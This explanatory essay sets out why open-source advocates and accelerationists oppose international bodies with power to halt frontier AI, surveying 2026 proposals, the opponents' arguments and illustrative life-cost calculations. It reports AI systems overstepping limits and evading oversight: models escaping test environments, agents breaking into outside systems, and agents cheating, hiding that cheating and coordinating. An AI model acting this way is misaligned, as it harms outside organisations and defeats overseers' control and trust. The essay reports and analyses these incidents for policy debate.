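# Why open-source advocates and accelerationists oppose international bodies that could halt AI

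## What a body with power to halt AI would be, and who opposes it

Since 2023, some AI companies, researchers and governments have proposed international arrangements to slow or stop the development of the most capable AI systems. The strongest arrangement would include a halting body, an international institution with legal power to stop the training or deployment of an AI system. No such body exists, but the idea has met steady opposition, mainly from open-source advocates, who want AI models to be free for anyone to download, and accelerationists, who want the technology to advance as fast as possible.

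Open-source advocates and accelerationists oppose proposals like the one in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), published in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026. Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, urged governments to prohibit AI that is vastly more capable than humans, fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's security forces. Miotti believes that nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control, so the only safe course is not to build it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has rejected a ban of this kind. He thinks the danger is speculative and that a ban would do harm by leaving AI in the hands of a few companies.

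### What there is to halt

A regulator could intervene during an AI model's training or its deployment. During training, computers in large data centers adjust billions of numerical values, called weights, until the model performs well. During deployment, the developer lets people use the finished model, usually over the internet from the developer's own servers. Many proposals set a legal threshold based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, because it is easier to measure than capability. Most of these proposals are meant to cover only frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time.

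If an authority halts only deployment, the trained model still exists, so its developer can keep using it internally and someone could steal it. Halting training avoids both problems, but the authority then has to act on a forecast, because nobody can fully test a model before it exists.

The United States has already imposed something close to a deployment halt. The newsletter X-Risk Daily (2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to cut off foreign access to its most capable systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Miotti says Anthropic had to disable both models. The United States acted alone, under its own law, and the order covered access to finished models, not training.

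The order worked because Anthropic's models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. But anyone can download a model with open weights, run it on their own machines and alter it. (People often call such models open source, though many developers keep the training data to themselves.) Once thousands of copies are in circulation, the developer cannot recall them, even if ordered to. An authority that wanted to keep a dangerous open model out of use would have to act before its release. Open-source advocates therefore have more at stake in the design of a body that could halt AI than companies that sell access to closed models do.

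### An inspection agency

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI, wrote that they expected the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely models were deployed, and set security requirements for them.

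These powers go further than the comparison with the IAEA suggests. The IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. It does not license or close reactors, and when it finds a breach, its board can only report it to the UN Security Council. OpenAI's proposed authority would have dealt with developers directly. Yet the three did not list the power to stop a training run. The closest they came was to suggest separately that leading developers might agree, with the backing of a new organization, to limit how much frontier capability could grow each year. They also did not specify who would govern the authority or where the threshold would lie. They expected companies to adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, followed by individual countries, before any agency existed.

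The plan exempted companies and open-source projects working below "a significant capability threshold" from licenses and audits. It would apply to open models only if they crossed that threshold, and they have since moved steadily towards it. OpenAI's leaders also argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether. They wrote that this would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even such a regime might fail. Opponents of a body that could halt AI now make much the same point.

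### Slowdowns with government backing

By 2026 the heads of the leading companies were instead asking for a coordinated slowdown. Companies or states would agree to develop AI more slowly, with or without an institution to enforce the agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, moved towards this position in stages.

Amodei began with national law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he argued that political institutions were falling far behind the technology. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes his plan as one in which outside assessors would test powerful models, and the state could block or reverse the deployment of any they judged an unacceptable risk. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. According to a summary on the developer site BestHub,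 the rule would apply to developers that use more than 10^25 operations of training compute and have either AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion. If that is right, a university or a small company could train a model above the compute threshold and still be exempt. Amodei was proposing a national power over deployment, not an international body or a veto over training.

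The same month, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided that the company's global peers agreed and someone could enforce the terms, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier. According to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), they asked Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

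The fullest plan came in September, in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for going further. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He had changed his mind since the start of the year, when he argued in an essay that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on.

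His plan has three parts, and each binds a different group:

- Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, checking its safety practices and reporting incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support, because agreements among competitors can raise legal problems.
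- The United States and other democracies try to reach terms with authoritarian governments, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

The plan sets no numerical trigger. Companies would take the time they needed to make a model safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Amodei said that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors an international slowdown, defines pacing a little more strictly in *How to pace the US frontier*, as controlling when AI above a specified capability level gets built within a jurisdiction. The group suggests that starting with domestic rules and extending them abroad later may be wise.

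OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman returned to the subject on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed that frontier companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that each company would have to show that its safeguards worked before it crossed the next threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reasoning that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that faithfully pursues what people want, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

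*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a week earlier their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing limits on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity indicates greater capability, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Under this scheme, the companies would set the limits, a missing safety case would trigger them, and they would bind only the companies that signed. A developer of open models that didn't sign would face no penalty unless governments imposed one.

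In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). He did not say who would decide. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body to test frontier models, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organization that supervises American stockbrokers. He expects that industry would probably have to fund it, which would not reassure anyone already worried about regulatory capture, the economists' term for large companies writing the rules to suit themselves.

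### A treaty ban

Miotti's treaty would go well beyond any of this. Each member country would ensure that nobody on its territory developed superintelligence. The ban would formally bind only the members, but they would pressure everyone else to follow it. If someone elsewhere tried to develop superintelligence, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. Their governments would decide when to act, and Miotti describes no new agency for this. Miotti repeated the demand in September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

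Supporters argue that such a ban is enforceable because advanced AI depends on a few chip suppliers and on data centers that are hard to hide. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that TSMC needs, and most of the leading designs come from Nvidia in the United States. The data centers use as much power as small cities and show up in satellite images. Miotti notes that the Federation of American Scientists tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using freely available pictures. He also concedes that within a few years, better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could reduce the necessary resources to a level inspectors can't detect.

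Defining what would trigger a ban is harder, because Miotti defines superintelligence by what a finished system could do, and a ban has to take effect before anyone finishes one. A working treaty would need some quantity that inspectors can check in advance. Researchers have drafted an agreement that uses limits on training compute for this purpose.

The nuclear precedent is also weaker than Miotti suggests. He points out that no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons during or after the drafting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the world has so far survived. Miotti argues that a single superintelligence could be fatal, so his treaty would have to stop anyone from building one, whereas the nuclear treaty only limited the spread of weapons.

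### What governments have offered

At the United Nations in September 2026, several world leaders called for pacing and coordination. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls and asked for practical solutions to follow.

Britain has since made the most definite offer. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed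 international standards for discussion. The announcement includes no new institution, compute threshold, penalties or power to stop a training run or a release. The first guardrail comes closest to such a power, but Burnham has not said who would step in.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI, and he repeated this at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In June, the historian Niall Ferguson wrote in a Hoover Institution paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), that he saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. Even Miotti grants that Washington has minimal appetite for international cooperation.

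American policy does include some oversight of AI, however. Besides the June order against Anthropic, the administration has set up voluntary reviews of models before release. It also has a dialogue with China on AI, and the Washington think tank IFP wants it to use those talks to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement. But the government keeps control of these measures itself. Since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all American companies, an international body with power to halt AI would have little legal authority over frontier development unless the United States joined.

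### The opponents

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for years but has left the company. He now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up that takes a different approach to AI from the language models behind today's chatbots. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, built much of the company's standing in AI on its open-weight Llama models. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. Andreessen also wrote the Techno-Optimist Manifesto (2023), in which he argues that people will die if AI is delayed. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022. Its followers regard faster technological growth as good and central control as the main danger. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who started the chip company Extropic. Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which sells the chips that a limit on compute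 would restrict. He belongs to none of these groups but also dislikes the idea of a slowdown.

Some people who favor going slower also worry about who would be in charge. Huamani reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed deliberate pacing but wrote that it "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". Elon Musk backed Amodei's essay but doubts that government officials understand the technology well enough to decide on releases. He would rather have competitors examine each other's models.

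Only part of the opposition concerns an international body. LeCun has rejected a treaty ban, and in a 2023 essay Andreessen ridiculed the idea of a world government that polices computers. The e/acc objection to central control implies opposition to any body that could halt AI. In September 2026, Zuckerberg and Huang were talking about a slowdown or about regulation in general. Zuckerberg wrote that every AI company already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and faces "significant liability" if it does not, so each should set its own pace. Huang said that market forces made new laws and regulations unnecessary. Huamani quotes neither of them on a treaty or an international agency. It is fair to infer that they would oppose one, since their reasons count against any outside authority over a company's pace.

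## The open-source case: Yann LeCun and Meta

Yann LeCun and Mark Zuckerberg both want powerful AI models to be free to download, but for different reasons. LeCun thinks that human-level AI still needs major discoveries and that talk of catastrophe helps a few companies take control of the technology. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence within a few years and thinks it will be safest if everyone has access to it.

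### LeCun's argument

LeCun's argument starts with the limits of today's AI. Shortly before the Bletchley Park AI summit of November 2023, he told the Financial Times that current models lacked planning, true reasoning and an understanding of the world. Human-like AI would take several "conceptual breakthroughs", according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. He had no doubt, though, that machines would eventually surpass people in most areas.

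LeCun made much the same case in Seoul in October 2026. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, quotes him as saying that no robot can yet do what a ten-year-old can. Language models work by predicting the next word, so they excel where sequences are predictable, as in coding and mathematics. The physical world is much less predictable. His company, AMI Labs, is therefore building "world models", which are meant to predict how an action will change the surroundings.

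LeCun argues that nobody can write sensible safety rules for human-level AI without knowing its design. He has compared limiting research now to banning jet engines in 1920, long before anyone had built one. Engineers made jets safe by building and correcting them, and he expects AI to become safe the same way. He said in Seoul that developing AI with proper standards would be safer than building a jet. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, also records his argument that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear.

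LeCun would let governments regulate products that contain AI, such as driver-assistance systems, but not research and development. His position rules out any power to stop a training run but could allow some power over deployment. Aviation regulators have this kind of power, since they certify an aircraft before it carries passengers and can ground a fleet.

Open weights are hard to place in this scheme because a developer who publishes them is both sharing research and releasing a working product. LeCun counts them as research, while a regulator worried about misuse would count them as a product. In his 2023 testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, LeCun defended the free exchange of "open source code, and trained models" alongside ideas and scientific papers, according to NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*.

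LeCun has also criticized a halt on deploying closed models, comparing Washington's June order against Anthropic to banning the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*).

### The charge against the leading companies

Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* describes a 2023 post in which LeCun named Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei as the people "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". LeCun argued that if they frightened governments into outlawing open models, a handful of companies would control the systems through which everyone else gets information.

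On November 22, 2026, he repeated the charge, this time against Amodei alone, in response to a clip of Amodei testifying to Congress. He wrote that Amodei had exaggerated the dangers since GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to make open models illegal and keep control. He called this a new "medieval obscurantism". A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), traces the clip to a Senate hearing in July 2023. Amodei told the senators that a company running its own model can monitor users and cut them off, but loses that control over a model it releases openly.

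GPT-2 is a fair example for LeCun to pick. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then vice president of research, held back the full model, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Cornell researchers later rated the credibility of its output on a ten-point scale. The full version scored 6.91 and a version half its size, already public, scored 6.72, so withholding the larger one had prevented very little. But a false alarm about fake text is weak evidence about the danger of models that can now break into computer systems.

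In July 2026 Amodei wrote for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". But he wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. A weaker version of LeCun's worry still applies, because a test could shut out open models in practice if passing it depended on safeguards that any user can remove.

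LeCun's two accounts of Amodei are also hard to reconcile. In October he told Fortune that Amodei was "completely deluded", which suggests a sincere mistake. In November he described a plan to win control. Either account could be true of someone who was right about the danger, so disputing his motives cannot settle whether the danger is real.

### A model trained by many countries

LeCun does support one kind of international project. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) describes his keynote speech at the United Nations' Open Source Week in June 2026. He predicted that AI would soon mediate all our dealings with digital information. He said it would be "very dangerous" for cultural diversity, democracy and human rights if a few companies on the American West Coast and in China owned these systems.

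Most countries cannot afford to build such a model alone, so LeCun wants them to train one together through federated learning. Each country or institution would digitize its own cultural material, train on it locally, and share only the resulting weights, not the data. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI, is using this method in Project Tapestry, with LeCun as chief science adviser. Delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed with him that open models were the only way for poorer countries to be more than consumers of AI.

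Tapestry would give its members a shared model but no power to stop other models. It could even make it harder for an international body to halt AI. Inspectors would have to add up training compute across many countries, and if the partners all held copies of a model that turned out to be dangerous, no single government could withdraw it.

### Whether the danger is speculative

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, shares LeCun's skepticism. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence was "a science-fiction term" and that the public debate about it had become very harmful. But since the summer of 2026, both men have had to explain a series of real incidents.

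On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of outside organizations during security tests. Anthropic later found a fourth. In all four, the evaluators had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

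LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about these events. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" inside test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks many AI labs do not understand cybersecurity and that the incidents were "totally preventable".

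Anthropic agrees with part of this. It concluded in its September assessment that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. The models never pursued anything beyond the exercise they had been set, tried to hide what they had done, or coordinated with other agents.

In July, Anthropic had also offered an explanation close to LeCun's, that these were mainly operational failures and the models had mistaken real targets for part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation after further experiments, in which its researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from various points in one incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributed the behavior to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence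 in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. In one simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic warns that behavior in a simulation may not carry over to the real world.

A separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute fits LeCun's explanation less well, because the evaluators had deliberately switched on internet access, so the model did not get out through a leak. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. Better isolation would have prevented this harm too, and the institute no longer allows internet access by default.

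Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, takes a much darker view. In September, he wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified. Twelve days later, he told the UN Security Council that they had acted against instructions and altered their answers to hide their cheating, according to *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. He was describing incidents across several companies, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. His account does not contradict Anthropic's finding of no concealment, which covers only its own four cases. He called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls in an interview reported in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio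 tells AFP* (2026).

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, was more measured in its February 2026 edition, published before any of these disclosures. It concluded that existing systems could not permanently escape human control but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. LeCun's statement in Seoul that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity is consistent with the first of these findings.

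The incidents do not show that AI is likely to cause human extinction. To cause it, a system would have to pursue a harmful aim for a long time, resist every attempt to stop it, and have the means to kill people on an enormous scale. None of the disclosed cases comes close to this, and nobody can derive a probability of extinction from them. LeCun is right that the argument about extinction still rests on a forecast.

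Anthropic's tests weaken one of LeCun's main reassurances. He has long argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, so people have no reason to expect clever machines to turn on them. But the models in the tests harmed outsiders simply by trying too hard to finish an exercise. Hinton's warning also requires no desire for power. Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that Hinton thinks an AI may derive subgoals, intermediate steps towards its assigned goal, that lead it to want to get rid of people.

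LeCun's criticism of language models also gives a reason for caution. He asked in Seoul how anyone can be sure a system will act safely if it cannot predict the consequences of its actions. He was referring to today's agents, which are built on language models. He concludes that the industry should build something better, but companies are deploying these agents now. He also excludes software from the things he says AI does badly, and both cyberattacks and much of AI research require software skill. If many labs are as bad at security as he says, that is an argument for outside inspection, though not necessarily for a power to halt AI.

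### Zuckerberg's balance of power

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg bases his argument on people wanting incompatible things, not on superintelligence being far off. He argues that any single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone. He therefore wants many people and businesses to have their own AI agents, which would compete and keep each other in check, as people and institutions do in a democracy. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

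This objection is stronger against some proposals than others. A body that let a few approved labs continue and stopped everyone else would create the concentration of power Zuckerberg fears. Miotti's treaty would forbid superintelligence to everyone, including governments, so no one would hold the power Zuckerberg wants to spread. Conflicting values are also less of an obstacle to a ban than to a single benevolent machine, because countries that disagree about how to live can still agree that they do not want to be wiped out.

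Zuckerberg uses cybersecurity as an example. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent hacking tool, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use the tools to find and repair flaws, and every system would end up more secure than today. He points out that Hugging Face relied on widely available open models to patch its vulnerabilities.

The thought experiment compares two end points and leaves out the period between them. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender has to find and fix all of them, including those in old equipment that nobody maintains. Equal access makes the world safer only if repairs outpace attacks. Zuckerberg expects repairs to stay ahead permanently once AI can make most of the world's code verifiably secure, but that has not happened yet. Until then, he proposes that labs give the government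 unfinished versions of new models so that it can strengthen critical systems before release. This is a sensible precaution, but it departs from equal access by giving defenders the tool first.

Biology is a harder case for LeCun, because the human body can't be updated like software. Amodei worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defense would take years even in the best case. He does not claim to know that attackers will have the advantage, and he wants models tested before release to find out.

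Zuckerberg replies that harmful compounds have been available to bad actors for decades and have rarely caused a serious problem. He would control physical materials, speed up the development of treatments, and adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to appear. That could work for a closed model, because its developer can add safeguards or shut it down. Nobody can recall open weights, so for an open model the adjustment would come too late. A developer who waits can still release the model next year.

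If Zuckerberg is right about concentration, waiting could also be irreversible, because a lab that kept its best models to itself might gain a lead that nobody could undo. The choice between open and closed release therefore depends on which mistake is more likely, and on whether a less drastic remedy, such as outside control over the closed labs, could prevent such a lead.

### Self-improvement and the call to coordinate

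Zuckerberg himself describes how the balance could fail. He supposes that a self-improving AI might learn to get at least 100 times more intelligence out of each gigawatt of computing. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute, and become "the singular superintelligence we fear".

If the system has a share *f* of the world's compute and uses it 100 times as efficiently as everyone else, its effective compute exceeds everyone else's combined when 100*f* is greater than 1 − *f*. This happens when *f* passes 1/101, or just under 1%.

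Zuckerberg's remedy is for Meta, other frontier labs and cloud companies to build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while devoting a "significant majority" of it to people's own goals. A majority would not be enough by itself. If self-improving systems had 10% of the compute and the same hundredfold advantage, they would outweigh the other 90% by about eleven to one. The labs would also have to pass each gain on quickly to the systems that serve people. He says competitors copy innovations within months, but that might be too slow.

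He adds that labs should watch a self-improving system's objectives, and that if there is any sign of harmful behavior, "we should coordinate and adjust appropriately". He does not say what would count as a sign, who would judge it, or what would happen if one lab refused. He also calls a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" and writes that delaying American releases by even a month could give the lead away. Companies that believe this would find it hard to agree on a pause during an emergency, which is a good reason to settle the terms beforehand.

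Five weeks later, after Amodei proposed a way to do that, Zuckerberg declined and said that each lab should set its own pace. He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months on safety grounds, and that "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would" (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He again urged labs to spend most of their compute on serving people, not on a race towards self-improvement. But the Muse delay shows only that one company can hold back one product, which does not help if a less careful competitor carries on.

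Meta's policy on open release has also shifted. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. A year later Meta joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others in a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In the August essay, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would soon resume releasing "some" open models now that its new AI division was up and running, which explains the timing but not why the concerns of 2025 had become less pressing.

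In the same essay, Zuckerberg does accept a check on Meta's releases, writing that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He thinks an industry-wide version would also be useful, but has not said whether it could block a company that disagreed.

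## The accelerationist case: Andreessen Horowitz and e/acc

While LeCun and Zuckerberg argue mainly about who should control powerful AI, accelerationists care more about when it arrives, because they think every year of delay causes deaths. Marc Andreessen made this argument bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). His firm still promotes the essay, and on January 1, 2026, it reposted an October 2023 podcast episode about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

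### Delay as a form of killing

Andreessen expects AI to find cures and to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that an unbuilt AI could have prevented "a form of murder". As premises and a conclusion, his argument is:

1. AI will prevent many deaths that would otherwise happen.
2. If people slow AI down, it will come too late for some of those it would have saved.
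3. Anyone who blocks a life-saving technology is responsible for the resulting deaths, as a killer would be.
4. Therefore, slowing AI is a form of killing.

He also thinks the public would bear most of the loss. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value.

The first premise is a reasonable forecast. The second depends on what a halting body would stop. If it stopped only the training of new frontier models, doctors and drug researchers would keep every model they already had. The people who died because of the halt would be those whom only a better model could have saved.

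The third premise is the weakest. A drug regulator who demands another year of trials may let patients die, but few people would call that murder, because the regulator doesn't intend anyone's death. The premise can also be used against Andreessen, because if failing to prevent a death counts as killing, someone who blocks a halt that would have averted a disaster is a killer too. It would be more sensible to compare the number of deaths on each side than to talk of murder, but Andreessen does not make that comparison.

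### How many lives a halt might cost

The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose better AI would save 1 million lives a year and a halting body delayed it for ten years. The delay would cost 10 million lives, or about 0.12% of the world's 8.2 billion people. If the halt lowered the probability of human extinction by *r*, it would save 8.2 billion × *r* lives on average. It would therefore save more lives than it cost if

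*r* > 10 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0012,

which is 0.12 percentage points, or about one chance in 820. A halt that cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.5% would pass this test about four times over.

The greater the benefits of AI, the more a halt would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be justified. Roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes. If AI could have prevented all of those deaths, a ten-year halt would lead to 600 million deaths and would have to cut the risk by more than 7 percentage points. The required reduction is much smaller if we also count the future generations who would never be born after an extinction.

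An accelerationist can answer that the reduction in risk is a guess, since nobody knows whether a halt would make AI safer. They can also answer that a body with the power to halt AI might become a lasting tyranny, which would itself be a catastrophe. The table shows how each answer changes the result.

| Illustrative assumptions | Expected lives saved | Lives lost to delay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
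| The halt cuts extinction risk by 0.5 points | 41 million | 10 million | 31 million saved |
| The halt has only a 20% chance of achieving that cut | 8.2 million | 10 million | 1.8 million lost |
| The cut is certain, but the halting body adds a 0.8-point risk of lasting tyranny, counted as half as bad as extinction | 8.2 million, after subtracting the tyranny risk | 10 million | 1.8 million lost |
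| The cut is certain, but AI would have saved 10 million lives a year | 41 million | 100 million | 59 million lost |

If a halt might not reduce the risk of extinction, its expected benefit is smaller but not zero. In the second case, the halt saves more lives than it loses, on average, if its chance of working is above about 24%. But a halt could also raise the risk of extinction, for example if careful developers obeyed it and careless ones didn't. Lives would then be lost through both the delay and the added risk.

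The tyranny figure has to be net of any tyranny a halt would prevent. A government or company that alone had superintelligence could also become a tyrant, so a halt might prevent more tyranny than it caused.

Some people who want a slowdown accept part of Andreessen's reasoning. Amodei wrote on November 30, 2026, that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's great benefits. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require a deal with China. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate, and to resume slowly if the talks fail. A longer halt has to reduce the risk by more. If each year of delay loses 1 million lives, a twenty-year halt would need to cut the risk by about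 0.24 percentage points to break even.

### Why Andreessen puts the risk near zero

With these figures, the harm from delay settles the question only for someone who is nearly sure that a halt would do no good, as Andreessen is. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published four months before the manifesto, he calls the fear that AI will decide to kill people "a profound category error". He argues that evolution primed animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, has no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

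Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated the essay, noticed that Andreessen also promises AI tutors with infinite patience and compassion, but drops this language when he discusses danger. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he thinks Andreessen answered the question with name-calling. Andreessen's argument about goals also doesn't rule out harm, because a model can do harm simply by trying to finish a task, as the 2026 security tests showed.

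Andreessen asks a better question when he asks what would falsify the prediction of catastrophe. Researchers can test parts of it, such as how often a model exceeds its instructions. They can't run an experiment on extinction, so *r* remains a matter of judgment for both sides.

### Precaution and nuclear power

The precautionary principle is the idea of guarding against a serious harm before being certain of it. Its strong form requires inventors to prove a technology safe before anyone may use it. In the manifesto, Andreessen calls the principle "deeply immoral" and says it would have prevented virtually all progress since people first harnessed fire.

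Andreessen's main example is nuclear power. He claims that opponents of civilian reactors invented the precautionary principle to stop them, and he calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. He says President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, which would have made the United States energy independent.

His history of the principle is doubtful, since the principle grew out of West German environmental law in the early 1970s, when air pollution was a leading concern. But the nuclear example has some force, because countries without reactors often burned coal, and a regulator who thinks only about reactor accidents will miss the deaths caused by coal smoke. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971.

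The comparison with AI fails in the worst case. Engineers elsewhere could study the Chernobyl accident and improve their reactors, but nobody could learn from human extinction. The case for a halt also doesn't need the strong precautionary principle. The calculation above includes the lives lost to delay, and on some assumptions its result favors not halting.

The history of nuclear power also suggests that accidents can slow a technology more than caution does. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and Germany shut eight reactors soon after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. An accelerationist might therefore favor a slower pace now to avoid a backlash later. The writer Venkatesh Rao sums up his accelerationist case for pacing as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" (*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, 2026).

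### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen also explains calls for regulation using "bootleggers and Baptists," a phrase the economist Bruce Yandle coined in 1983 for a common political alliance. Baptists argued for bans on selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wicked, and bootleggers profited because the bans removed their legal competitors.

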